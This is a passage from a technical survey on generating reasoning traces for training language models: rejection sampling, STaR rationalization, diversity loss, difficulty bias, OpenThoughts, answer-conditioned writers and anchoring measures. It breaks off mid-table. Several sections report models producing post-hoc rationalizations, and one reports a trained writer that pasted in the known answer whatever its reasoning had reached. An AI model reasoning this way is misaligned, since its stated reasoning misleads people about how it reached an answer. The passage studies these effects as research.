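Later work suggests that a capable teacher doesn't need a calculation check. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, at non-zero temperature and checked only the final answers. The resulting data still improved several student models. This makes GPT-J's weakness the better-supported explanation, though a calculation check might have made some of its data usable.

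The training procedures also differed. Yuan and colleagues trained once and kept the human solutions in the training data. STaR trained over many rounds on the model's own output, so flawed reasoning could accumulate. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same model.

Even when it does no harm, a higher temperature may change the wording of a solution more than the approach. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct solutions to programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They then measured pass@8 on two held-out benchmarks. With four samples per training problem, raising the temperature to 1.5 increased average pass@8 from 1.1% to 2.1%. Having the model plan different approaches before writing its solutions increased it to about 7%.

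### Whether self-training narrows a model's solutions

Training a model on its own accepted traces can, in principle, reduce the range of solutions it finds. Suppose 75% of a model's correct traces for a problem use a common method and 25% use a rare one. Filtering preserves those proportions on average, but a dataset holds only a few traces per problem. With four accepted traces, there is a 32% chance that all use the common method. Fine-tuning on those four makes the model less likely to use the rare method, so the method is more likely to be absent from the next round too. Choosing the most likely token at every step, as STaR did, speeds up this narrowing because each problem yields only one solution.

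Researchers often look for this narrowing with pass@k, which can show that a model has stopped solving some problems but not that it has stopped using some methods. A model that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@k whether it uses one method or five. Average pass@k over a set of problems, however, depends on how the successes are distributed among them. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 50% and an average pass@8 of 99.6%. One that always solves the first and never the second has the same average pass@1, but its average pass@8 is also 50%. A model whose pass@k rises at small k and falls at large k has therefore become more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others.

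Older experiments disagree about how often this happens. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tracked several rounds of expert iteration (repeated rejection sampling and fine-tuning). Solution variety rose over the first two rounds, then fell while single-answer accuracy was still improving slightly. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) also found that variety fell as accuracy rose over repeated rounds. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), however, a self-trained version of Google's PaLM 2-L beat the original model at every k tested, although its lead was usually largest at k = 1.

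The programming experiment by Gurung and colleagues shows a mild version of the expected pattern. It compares ordinary rejection sampling with two methods that have the model choose an approach before writing a solution. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches with an estimated probability for each. In GROOT, it builds a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. The model then receives each approach as a hidden instruction and writes a trace as if it had thought of it unaided. The table gives results on problems that the starting model almost never solved. The training problems come from Cobalt, as do the separate problems used for testing, and the last two columns average the two benchmarks kept out of training.

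| Training data | Cobalt pass@8 | Cobalt pass@64 | Other benchmarks pass@8 | Other benchmarks pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.6% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 draws | 4.9% | 19.8% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 draws | 6.3% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 draws | 14.3% | 30.2% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| GROOT, 4 draws | 14.1% | 30.5% | 6.7% | 15.5% |

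On Cobalt, ordinary self-training with four draws improved pass@8 and slightly reduced pass@64. Even with sixteen times as many draws, pass@64 did not rise above its starting point. Choosing approaches in advance takes only one extra planning call per problem, and it improved both measures by a wide margin. It also produced more correct solutions from the same number of draws, which could have explained the gain, so Gurung and colleagues tested this by training on the failed attempts alone. This still gave a pass@8 of 5.0% to 5.4% on the other benchmarks, well above the result for ordinary correct traces. On hard programming problems at least, the range of approaches seems to have mattered more than the number of correct examples.

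The strongest counter-evidence comes from Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, using either rejection sampling that kept the shortest correct trace out of eight or GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same problem. Over three runs of each, rejection sampling increased the number of different answers per problem by 0.56, and GRPO reduced it by 1.30. GSM8K questions have one right answer, so much of this gap reflects a greater range of mistakes. But the correct solutions were also more varied after rejection sampling, with 51% of their three-word sequences unique, compared with 44% after GRPO.

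This extra variety brought no visible benefit. After training, pass@1 was 57.1% for rejection sampling and 63.4% for GRPO, while pass@8 was about 91% and pass@32 about 97% for both. On the harder problems of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, the rejection-sampled model fell 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at k = 1, 2 and 4. Training only on the shortest traces may have contributed to this drop, but Rath and colleagues did not try another selection rule. Their result shows that self-training does not always make a model's output more uniform, though greater variety may not improve the model.

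The data can also be designed to preserve variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on board games narrowed a model's choices more than its gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented this. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), training on deliberately different solutions made a model's correct answers more varied on mathematics problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts. On problems it solved more often, its answers became less varied than those of a model trained on one solution per problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that reasoning models and ordinary chat models lose variety at different stages of training but end up at similar levels. The timing varied with the training data, but the comparison cannot show that the data caused the difference.

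### Easy questions crowd out hard ones

Equal sampling also affects how much of the dataset comes from hard questions. With 16 draws, a question with an acceptance rate of 0.9 yields 14.4 accepted traces on average, and one with a rate of 0.05 yields 0.8. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, the hard questions supply only about 5% of the traces, and 44% of the hard questions have no trace. Keeping at most one trace per question raises the hard questions' share to about 36%, but discards the variety that Yuan and colleagues found useful.

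In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in a short-video recommender. The model reads a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, represented by codes, then writes its reasoning and a ranking. One candidate is known to have held the user's interest. They drew eight traces for each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first valid one, if any, that ranked this candidate at the top.

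| Candidates in the list | Prompts with an accepted trace | Expected from eight random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 57% |
| 20 | 41% | 34% |
| 30 | 34% | 24% |
| 50 | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |

The middle column is for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the figures for the 8-billion-parameter version are similar. Lists of 100 made up 15% of the prompts but only 6% of the accepted traces. Lists of 10 made up 10% of the prompts and 19% of the accepted traces.

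The last column is calculated assuming random guessing. With ten candidates, eight random choices all miss with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Coverage on short lists was barely higher than chance, so many of the accepted traces may have reached the right answer by luck. Training on them did not help. The smaller model's ranking score barely changed, from 0.225 to 0.223, and the larger model's fell from 0.237 to 0.211. RLVR on the same prompts, with partial credit for placing the right video near the top, raised the larger model's score to 0.277. Rejection sampling probably failed here more because of lucky guesses and the all-or-nothing test than because of the shortage of long lists.

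Mathematics is a cleaner case because guessing rarely produces a right answer. Tong and colleagues examined part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set made by rejection sampling from the MATH training problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the sampled solutions. The dataset had no sampled solution for 51.1% of the problems at that level.

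### Giving hard questions more draws

Tong and colleagues proposed two remedies. Uniform keeps sampling until every question has 40 correct traces. Prop2Diff ("proportional to difficulty") collects correct traces in proportion to each question's failure rate, from at least one up to 192 for the hardest. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using the same teacher and about 590,000 training examples for each method. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

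| Student | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The weaker students gained several points and the stronger ones gained about one. For Llama3-8B, Prop2Diff raised accuracy on MATH by 6.9 points and lowered it by 0.6 on the easier GSM8K. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger students had already learned most of what they could from these training questions, so new questions would help them more than new traces.

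One trace per hard question was not enough. When Tong and colleagues added a single correct trace for every question that ordinary sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely improved. Easy questions needed far fewer traces. In small Prop2Diff datasets, ensuring that each easy question had a single trace improved GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

The extra traces take many draws to collect. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, 40 correct traces take 4,000 draws on average, and 190 take 19,000. Tong and colleagues therefore capped the number of draws per question. Reaching the target for 90% of questions took about 5 million draws for Uniform and over 15 million for Prop2Diff. For their final datasets they aimed for 95% and used about 150 million draws, or 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. They note that a lower target might work nearly as well.

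Heavy sampling can also add many bad traces for the hardest questions. A question that takes thousands of draws may have a wrong reference answer, and its few accepted traces are more likely to have matched that answer by luck. Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning, but their student models still improved, so the benefit of covering hard questions outweighed any loss of accuracy from bad traces.

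*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that takes less compute. It draws two traces for every question, then ten more for each question that still has no correct trace, then 100 more for each one that still has none. A question with an acceptance rate of 0.9 almost always gets a correct trace in the first two draws and yields about 1.9 correct traces on average. One with a rate of 0.05 takes about 65 draws on average and yields about 3.3. The scheme therefore gives the hard question more correct traces than the easy one without measuring difficulty separately.

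Liu and colleagues' results are too mixed to show whether their variant of rejection sampling helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another kind of self-generated trace, with and without the rejection-sampled traces. Adding the rejection-sampled traces raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.0% on MATH-500 but lowered it on two competition sets, from 52.5% to 50.0% on AMC 2023 and from 16.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024. They do not compare their variant with ordinary rejection sampling, so even the gain on MATH-500 could come from having more data.

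### More traces, filters and teachers in OpenThoughts

OpenThoughts, an open project to build training data for reasoning models, ran some of the most extensive controlled comparisons. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments in which the team changed one step of building the data at a time. For each, they normally built 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. The table gives three of these comparisons. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different questions.

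| Choice | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Traces per science question | 1 trace: 35.0; 4 traces: 35.8; 16 traces: 36.2 |
| Filtering of mathematics traces | none, with twice the data: 41.9; random half: 41.6; half chosen with GPT verification: 40.0 |
| Teacher for programming questions | QwQ-32B: 44.2; DeepSeek-R1: 42.3; Phi-4-reasoning-plus: 29.0 |

In a dataset of fixed size, using 16 traces per question instead of one reduces the number of different questions from 31,600 to about 2,000. The student still did slightly better with the smaller variety of questions. For mathematics, four traces per question worked best and 16 came second. Guha and colleagues chose 16 for all three subjects because it lets a limited supply of good questions fill a much larger dataset. Adding more sources of questions did not help either. For programming, the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3, while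 a mixture of 16 sources gave 36.4.

Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 mathematics traces and compared different rules for choosing 31,600 of them. Training on traces that a GPT model had verified gave lower scores than training on a random selection, by 3.4 points on the mathematics benchmarks. No filter clearly beat using all the traces in any of the three subjects, so the project left out filtering.

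Despite this result, matching traces to a trusted answer may still be useful. Two of the tests Guha and colleagues used, a model's verdict and agreement between traces, are less reliable than a reference answer. Their teacher was also a strong reasoning model, whose failed attempts probably contain much more useful reasoning than GPT-J's did. Difficulty bias may also help explain the result, because verification removes more traces from hard questions, so the surviving half may be easier than a random half. Guha and colleagues did not test this, but they found that choosing harder questions helped. Selecting programming questions that a model rated as difficult improved scores by about 6 points over random selection, and selecting mathematics questions that drew long responses improved them by about 4.

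QwQ-32B was the best teacher in all three subjects, even though DeepSeek-R1 outperformed it by 9% on one programming benchmark and 23% on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. A developer choosing a teacher would therefore do better to fine-tune small student models on samples from each candidate than to rely on a leaderboard.

The final dataset has 1.2 million traces for about 75,000 questions, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 on 12 benchmarks, while a model of similar size that DeepSeek-AI trained on about 800,000 of its own samples averaged 42.9. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

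### Small curated sets: s1 and LIMO

Results from two 2025 datasets seem to suggest the opposite. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1, and Ye and colleagues built LIMO, by hand-picking difficult, high-quality questions, about a thousand for each dataset. Yet fine-tuning on such a small set can noticeably improve a model's reasoning. In an even smaller case, Du and colleagues used only 50 traces from a reasoning model.

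Guha and colleagues compared their OpenThoughts data with LIMO and s1.1, an updated version of s1, by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The model scored higher with OpenThoughts across dataset sizes, and its scores kept rising as the OpenThoughts set grew from about a thousand examples to more than a million. The datasets differ in both questions and traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hand-picking examples. Still, for this model, a thousand good examples were far from enough to reach the best available result.

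The findings are compatible because the small sets show how much a model can gain from very few examples, while OpenThoughts shows how far the gains continue when a developer can use more. Both approaches favour difficult questions and differ mainly in when to stop adding data.

The best size for the training set seems to depend on the model's pre-training. Yuan and colleagues found that each doubling of the human-written data raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of points, with smaller gains for better pre-trained models. Tong and colleagues saw the same contrast with sampled traces. DeepSeekMath-7B, which was pre-trained on a large amount of mathematics, exceeded 50% on MATH after a few thousand examples and gained only about 3 more points as the set grew to nearly a million. Over the same range, models such as Mistral-7B gained more than 20. A small set can therefore bring a model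 close to its limit if its pre-training covered enough mathematics, but other models need many more examples.

### Matching the traces to the student

A student may also learn more from traces that resemble what it could have written itself. The OpenThoughts teacher comparison is consistent with this, since QwQ-32B was a better teacher than a stronger model. But Guha and colleagues did not measure how closely either teacher's traces resembled the student's own writing, so QwQ-32B's traces could have been better for other reasons.

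Gurung and colleagues more directly compared a larger model's traces with the student's own. The student had 4 billion parameters, and they chose Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct as the larger model partly because it reasons in a similar style. Training on the larger model's ordinary traces worked less well than training on student traces that covered deliberately varied approaches, even if those student traces were all incorrect. This shows that a larger teacher is not always better. It doesn't show that the student's traces worked better because they were more familiar, since the two sets also differed in variety.

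Other evidence favours the stronger teacher. Liu and colleagues compared their self-generated data with traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The student reached 84.2% on MATH-500 with the larger model's traces and at most 76.6% with its own. On AIME 2024, the figures were 26.7% and 16.7%. The student also wrote much longer answers after training on the larger model's traces, averaging 5,870 tokens on MATH-500 compared with 1,141 to 2,017 for the self-trained versions, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning at test time. A teacher's traces can be unfamiliar because they contain something the student has yet to learn, so choosing only the most familiar ones could remove the most useful examples.

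## Writing a trace with the answer in view

Answer-conditioned generation can supply traces for problems where every forward trace fails. For the 7^100 problem, the prompt would contain the question, the answer 9 and a request for the working. The developer then deletes the answer from the prompt and fine-tunes the student on the question and the trace, as if the trace had been written from the question alone.

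Zelikman and colleagues called this rationalization and made it the second half of STaR, using it only on questions the model had got wrong. For a multiple-choice question, they wrote "CORRECT" beside the right option, both in the question and in the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The model still had to write its reasoning and finish with an answer, and they kept the trace only if that answer was right. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on these traces and the accepted ones it had written without the hint.

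| Task | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Training questions with a hinted trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The GSM8K gain is about 8 of the 1,319 test questions, and the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer, so the gain is not evidence that hints helped. In integer addition, the model learned much faster with hints. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of fine-tuning. It also improved on several digit lengths at once, though unevenly, instead of learning them one by one.

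### Why hints helped some tasks more than others

Part of the explanation is that hints produced very few usable traces on GSM8K, because GPT-J could rarely write working that ended in the answer even when it was shown the answer. The 0.5% in the table is about 37 questions, and about 71% of the training questions still had no accepted trace.

The tasks also differ in how much of the working the answer reveals. In the addition task, the model writes one line per column, with the digits of the total so far and the carry. A known total supplies the digits for every line, so the model only has to work out the carries. In CommonsenseQA, the answer is one of five options, and a sentence or two is usually enough to connect it to the question. The answer to a word problem reveals much less. In the earlier pens and notebooks example, many calculations end in 18, and the total does not supply any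 of the intermediate figures.

On CommonsenseQA, training on hinted traces probably also helped the model to answer further questions unaided. Its forward traces covered 78.2% of the training questions in the run with hints and 69.7% in the run without. These figures count correct choices, however, even when the reasoning behind them is poor. In one hinted trace, the model was asked where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the option marked correct.

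### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of forward traces that end in the right answer. In the notation used for rejection sampling,

$$\pi(r \mid x, a^*) = \frac{\pi(a^* \mid x, r)\,\pi(r \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $r$ from the question alone, $\pi(a^* \mid x, r)$ is the probability that it then gives the right answer, and $Z(x)$ is the acceptance rate. The left-hand side is called the posterior. The numerator is the joint probability of the trace and the right answer, so the posterior is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls rejection sampling a "statistically correct" way to draw such traces.

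Writing a trace from the posterior directly, without discarding any, is much harder. The probability of each next token would have to be

$$\pi(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, a^*) = \pi(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x)\,\frac{Z(x, r_{\le t})}{Z(x, r_{<t})}$$

where $Z(x, r_{\le t})$ is the probability of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Suppose a forward trace for the remainder problem has got to "100 = 12 × 8 +". The model writes 4 with probability 0.6 and then reaches the right answer 95% of the time. It writes 6 with probability 0.4 and recovers from the slip 10% of the time. Under the posterior, the probability of 4 rises to 0.57/0.61, or 93%. The remaining 7% consists of traces that make the slip and correct it.

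But finding those success rates requires sampling many continuations. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that a model can easily score a complete text of question, trace and answer, but the token-by-token probabilities of the posterior are not easy to compute.

A model given the answer in its prompt continues the text in the way its training makes likely, rather than carrying out this calculation. Its training data includes many explanations by people who already knew the result. Its traces follow another distribution, $g(r \mid x, a^*)$, which may or may not be close to the posterior.

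### One draw or twenty

Suppose that, on some problem, 4% of a model's forward traces are sound and reach the right answer, 1% reach it by luck, and 95% are wrong. Rejection sampling then takes 20 draws on average per accepted trace, and 80% of the accepted traces are sound. A model given the answer nearly always ends with it, so it takes about one draw per accepted trace, but there is no guarantee that 80% of those traces are sound.

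The answer check accounts for the difference. In forward generation, a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, because every sound trace passes and only about 1 in 96 unsound traces does. The check therefore raises the share of sound traces from 4% to 80%. When the writer can see the answer, unsound traces pass too, so the check provides almost no evidence of sound reasoning.

Prompting with the answer can still be the more efficient method. If half of the prompted traces are sound, each sound one takes two draws on average, compared with 25 under rejection sampling. But half of the resulting dataset is then unsound, instead of a fifth, and the developer needs another test to identify the unsound traces. The share of sound traces could also exceed the 80% from rejection sampling, if seeing the answer helps the model find and fix its mistakes.

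Two papers offer proofs that conditioning on the answer improves the traces, and both concern the exact posterior. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, score a trace by the probability that the model gives the right answer after it. They show that the average score under the posterior is at least as high as under forward generation. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the result to any score $S$ that does not correlate negatively with that probability, which I write as $L$ below:

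$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[S] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}[S] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, S)}{Z}$$

If $S$ is 1 for a sound trace and 0 otherwise, the example gives 0.04 + 0.038/0.05 = 0.80, as before. The condition fails when the reference answer is wrong, because sound reasoning then tends to reach a different answer.

Even the exact posterior is a poor target on very hard problems if the model reaches most of its right answers by luck. To be useful on those problems, a prompted writer would have to do much better than the posterior by finding a derivation that the model almost never finds unaided.

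### The trace as a hidden cause of the answer

A latent variable is a quantity that helps produce the data but does not appear in it. In a dataset of questions and answers, the reasoning trace is a latent variable. The acceptance rate $Z(x)$ sums over all traces that might lead to the right answer.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, train a model to raise the average logarithm of $Z$. The gradient for one problem is

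$$\nabla \log Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, a^*)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(r, a^* \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient from the account of STaR, divided by $Z$, and dividing by $Z$ removes the weighting by acceptance rate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO keeps such a weighting, equal to $\sqrt{Z/(1-Z)}$, which is 3 at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 0.23 at 0.05.

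The standard way to train a model with latent variables is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step draws traces from the current model's posterior, and the M-step fine-tunes the model to make those traces and their answers more likely. *Beyond Human Data* describes repeated rejection sampling as EM, with sampling and filtering as the E-step and fine-tuning as the M-step. Ruan and colleagues use a similar loop to improve the thoughts their model inserts into ordinary web text.

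A prompted writer can take over the E-step, but it weakens the guarantee that makes EM attractive. For any writer $g$,

$$\log Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim g}\left[\log \frac{\pi(r, a^* \mid x)}{g(r \mid x, a^*)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(g \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, a^*)\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $g$ is from the posterior and is zero when they match. Fine-tuning on traces from $g$ raises the first term. If the KL term starts at zero, it cannot fall, so $\log Z$ must rise by at least as much as the first term. If the KL term starts above zero, it can shrink while the first term rises, and $\log Z$ may not improve, so the student can learn to reproduce answer-conditioned traces without getting more questions right.

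Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, uses hinted traces mainly as a starting point. It stores one trace per question, and the writer of the first trace may see the answer. Each time a question comes up in training, the model writes a new forward trace, which replaces the stored one if its answer is right. Hinted traces are therefore replaced quickly on easy questions and last longest on hard ones. TRICE also trains the model to make wrong attempts less likely.

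Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, training a learned prompt instead of the model's weights. On 27 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, TRICE averaged 72.8% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR with its hints. On GSM8K, rejection sampling did best with 77.9%, followed by TRICE with 74.7% and STaR with 53.5%. The researchers think STaR mostly memorised a fixed set of traces, so its poor result does not count against hints in particular.

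### Correcting the mix with importance weights

Importance weighting offers a way to draw traces from the prompted writer and still train on the posterior. Each trace gets the weight

$$w(r) = \frac{\pi(r, a^* \mid x)}{g(r \mid x, a^*)}$$

which is large for traces that the forward model writes more often than the prompted writer does. In the earlier example, treat the sound traces as one trace and the lucky ones as another. If the prompted writer produces each half the time, their weights are 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which restores the ratio of 80 to 20 without any rejected draws.

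Real traces are long, and the weight is a product over all their tokens. Suppose the forward model typically gives each token 0.99 times the probability that the prompted writer gives it. The product is about 0.0066 after 500 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000, so a 500-token trace counts about 150 times as much as a 1,000-token one. When Phan and colleagues tried a method with such weights, the traces sometimes shrank until they were empty.

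Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted writer, which was also being trained, learned to imitate forward reasoning almost to the end and then paste in the known answer, whatever the reasoning had led to. In one run, its KL divergence from the forward model was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer, so seeing the answer had barely changed the reasoning.

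Zhou and colleagues reduce the length problem by taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, which is 0.99 for both traces in the example. This makes the weights more stable but no longer exact. Zhou and colleagues also train the hinted writer on successful forward traces, with the answer added to the prompt, to discourage it from leaking the answer into its reasoning.

Their writer model produced eight traces for each of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. They added the trace with the highest weight to the problem's existing trace from a stronger model, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on both. The fine-tuned model averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% after training on the existing traces alone. When the writer was not given the answer, the average was 48.2%. Answer hints can therefore help in mathematics, at least with a specially trained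 writer and a way to choose among its traces.

Another option is to train the writer to match the posterior. Hu and colleagues use a method related to reinforcement learning to train the writer to produce each trace with probability proportional to its joint probability with the answer. *BRiTE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate the hidden reasoning. Both lose the main advantage of a simple prompt, which is that it needs no extra training.

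### When a bare answer is enough

Lee and colleagues found the clearest benefit from a simple prompt, on tasks where a model must predict the score people gave a text. They told the writer to evaluate the text "as if its score was" the human score, kept the evaluations that ended with that score, and fine-tuned the model on them without the hint. They compared this with STaR and with rejection sampling from one draw per question, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

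Giving the writer the score every time produced the best accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on one dataset and 15 of 20 on another. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judging correctness, accuracy was 43.9% with this method, 40.5% with STaR and 26.6% with rejection sampling. Sampling up to five times per question did not close the gap. STaR had more training examples in this case, so the amount of data does not explain its lower accuracy.

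These tasks suit the method well. The human score indicates which conclusion the trace should support, and with only five or seven possible scores, a forward trace can easily match the human one by luck. Training on hinted traces may also teach the model how often people give each score, which would raise accuracy without improving its judgement. Lee and colleagues did not expect a final answer to help much in complex mathematics and did not test it there.

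Lin and colleagues tested whether showing a model the answer can produce usable reasoning for questions that sampling misses. They chose 50 general-knowledge and reasoning questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times in a row, then gave it the answers. In over half of the cases, GPT-5 judged the new reasoning to be coherent and to show no sign that the model had seen the answer. One question was which renewable source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces. The model had originally answered hydroelectric power, on the grounds that water always flows. Given the correct answer, geothermal power, it produced the reasoning that water supplies vary, while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

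A model that fails a question eight times may still be able to solve it, since a model with an acceptance rate of 0.05 fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. A trace can also be coherent even if the model could not have found it for itself. *Beyond Human Data* left out answer hints after early trials in which they substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

Lin and colleagues then used answer-conditioned traces in reinforcement learning, training the model to bring its unaided reasoning closer to them. The method beat the best alternative by 3.3 points on general questions and 1.1 points in mathematics. Removing the term that pulled the two kinds of reasoning together slightly improved the mathematics results. They attribute this to the answer adding little in mathematics beyond exposing errors and showing the model when to stop.

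In the remainder problem, having the answer can help a model correct a mistake, but it doesn't supply a missing method. A model that can apply the method but wrongly writes 100 = 12 × 8 + 6 gets 12. Given the correct answer, 9, it can go back and find the error. A model that has not learned that the remainders repeat cannot infer the 12-step cycle from the 9, so it can state the answer but not derive it. For hard problems, Wu and colleagues therefore give the model part of the human solution as well as the answer, which supplies some of the missing steps.

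## Post-hoc rationalization: how a known answer marks the trace

Suppose the writer of a trace for the 7^100 problem has seen that the answer is 9 but does not know that the remainders repeat every 12 steps. It might write this:

> **Answer-conditioned trace (illustration).** I'll start with some small powers of 7. The remainders are 7 for 7^1, 10 for 7^2, 5 for 7^3 and 9 for 7^4. The fourth power is the useful one, because 100 is a multiple of 4. So 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4, which is 9.

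All the remainders are right, and the trace passes an answer check. But the writer picked the fourth power because it leaves a remainder of 9, then found a reason for the choice. That reason is wrong, since 96 is also a multiple of 4 and 7^96 leaves a remainder of 1. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalization, which means justifying an answer already fixed instead of deriving it.

A student trained on this trace has to predict "the fourth power" from the question alone, although the writer got it from the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a train-inference mismatch, because the writer has the answer and the student must reason without it. Rejection sampling also selects for the right answer, but the writer of an accepted forward trace did not know that answer, so it based every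 choice on the question and its own earlier text.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) shows this dependence by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher then reached that wrong answer about four to five times as often as a teacher with no answer in its prompt, which could match it only by chance. In one example, the correct option was C but the prompt gave A as the answer, so the teacher explained why A was correct and ruled out the other options.

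### Three measures of anchoring

The swap test shows whether the conclusion follows the prompt, but not how much the reasoning before it depends on the answer. Peng and colleagues call this dependence anchoring and measure it in three ways. In their experiments, the "answer" $a$ is usually a full written response to a chat question $x$, and $r$ is the trace that is supposed to lead to it.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

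$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_r(w),\, n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\, n_a(w)}$$

The sums run over the answer's content words that do not appear in the question. Here $n_r(w)$ and $n_a(w)$ are the number of times word $w$ occurs in the trace and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and is zero when the model is certain. It is the average amount of entropy that seeing the answer removes at each token of the trace:

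$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the remainder problem, a writer who knows neither the answer nor the cycle has no reason to prefer any of the first 12 powers, so the uncertainty is about 3.6 bits. Seeing the 9 removes nearly all of it, but only at a single token, which adds just 0.06 bits to the average over a 60-token trace. The measure can therefore miss a trace that depends on the answer at only one decisive step.

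Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the trace reveals about the answer. Let $\ell(a \mid \cdot)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its negative is the answer's surprisal, and the measure is the share of that surprisal which the trace removes, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(a \mid x, r) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)}\right)$$

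Lexical and probabilistic anchoring suit long responses better than short mathematical answers. Any complete derivation for the remainder problem ends by stating 9, so its lexical anchoring is at its maximum. If a model assigns equal probability to all 12 remainders before reading the trace and gives 9 a probability of 0.99 afterwards, probabilistic anchoring is above 0.99. A sound forward trace and the rationalized one above would both get these scores. A sound trace for a response of several hundred words can determine the main points but not the exact wording, so a high score is more suspicious there.

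### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the writer the answer and tell it not to reveal it. Peng and colleagues tested this on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with reference responses from Qwen3-Max. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the traces under several instructions. One was not to state or hint at anything in the reference response, and a harsher version added that "the Almighty Ruler" would punish any leak. The last row of the table shows their own method, in which the writer first plans the types of step. Lower scores are better.

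| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
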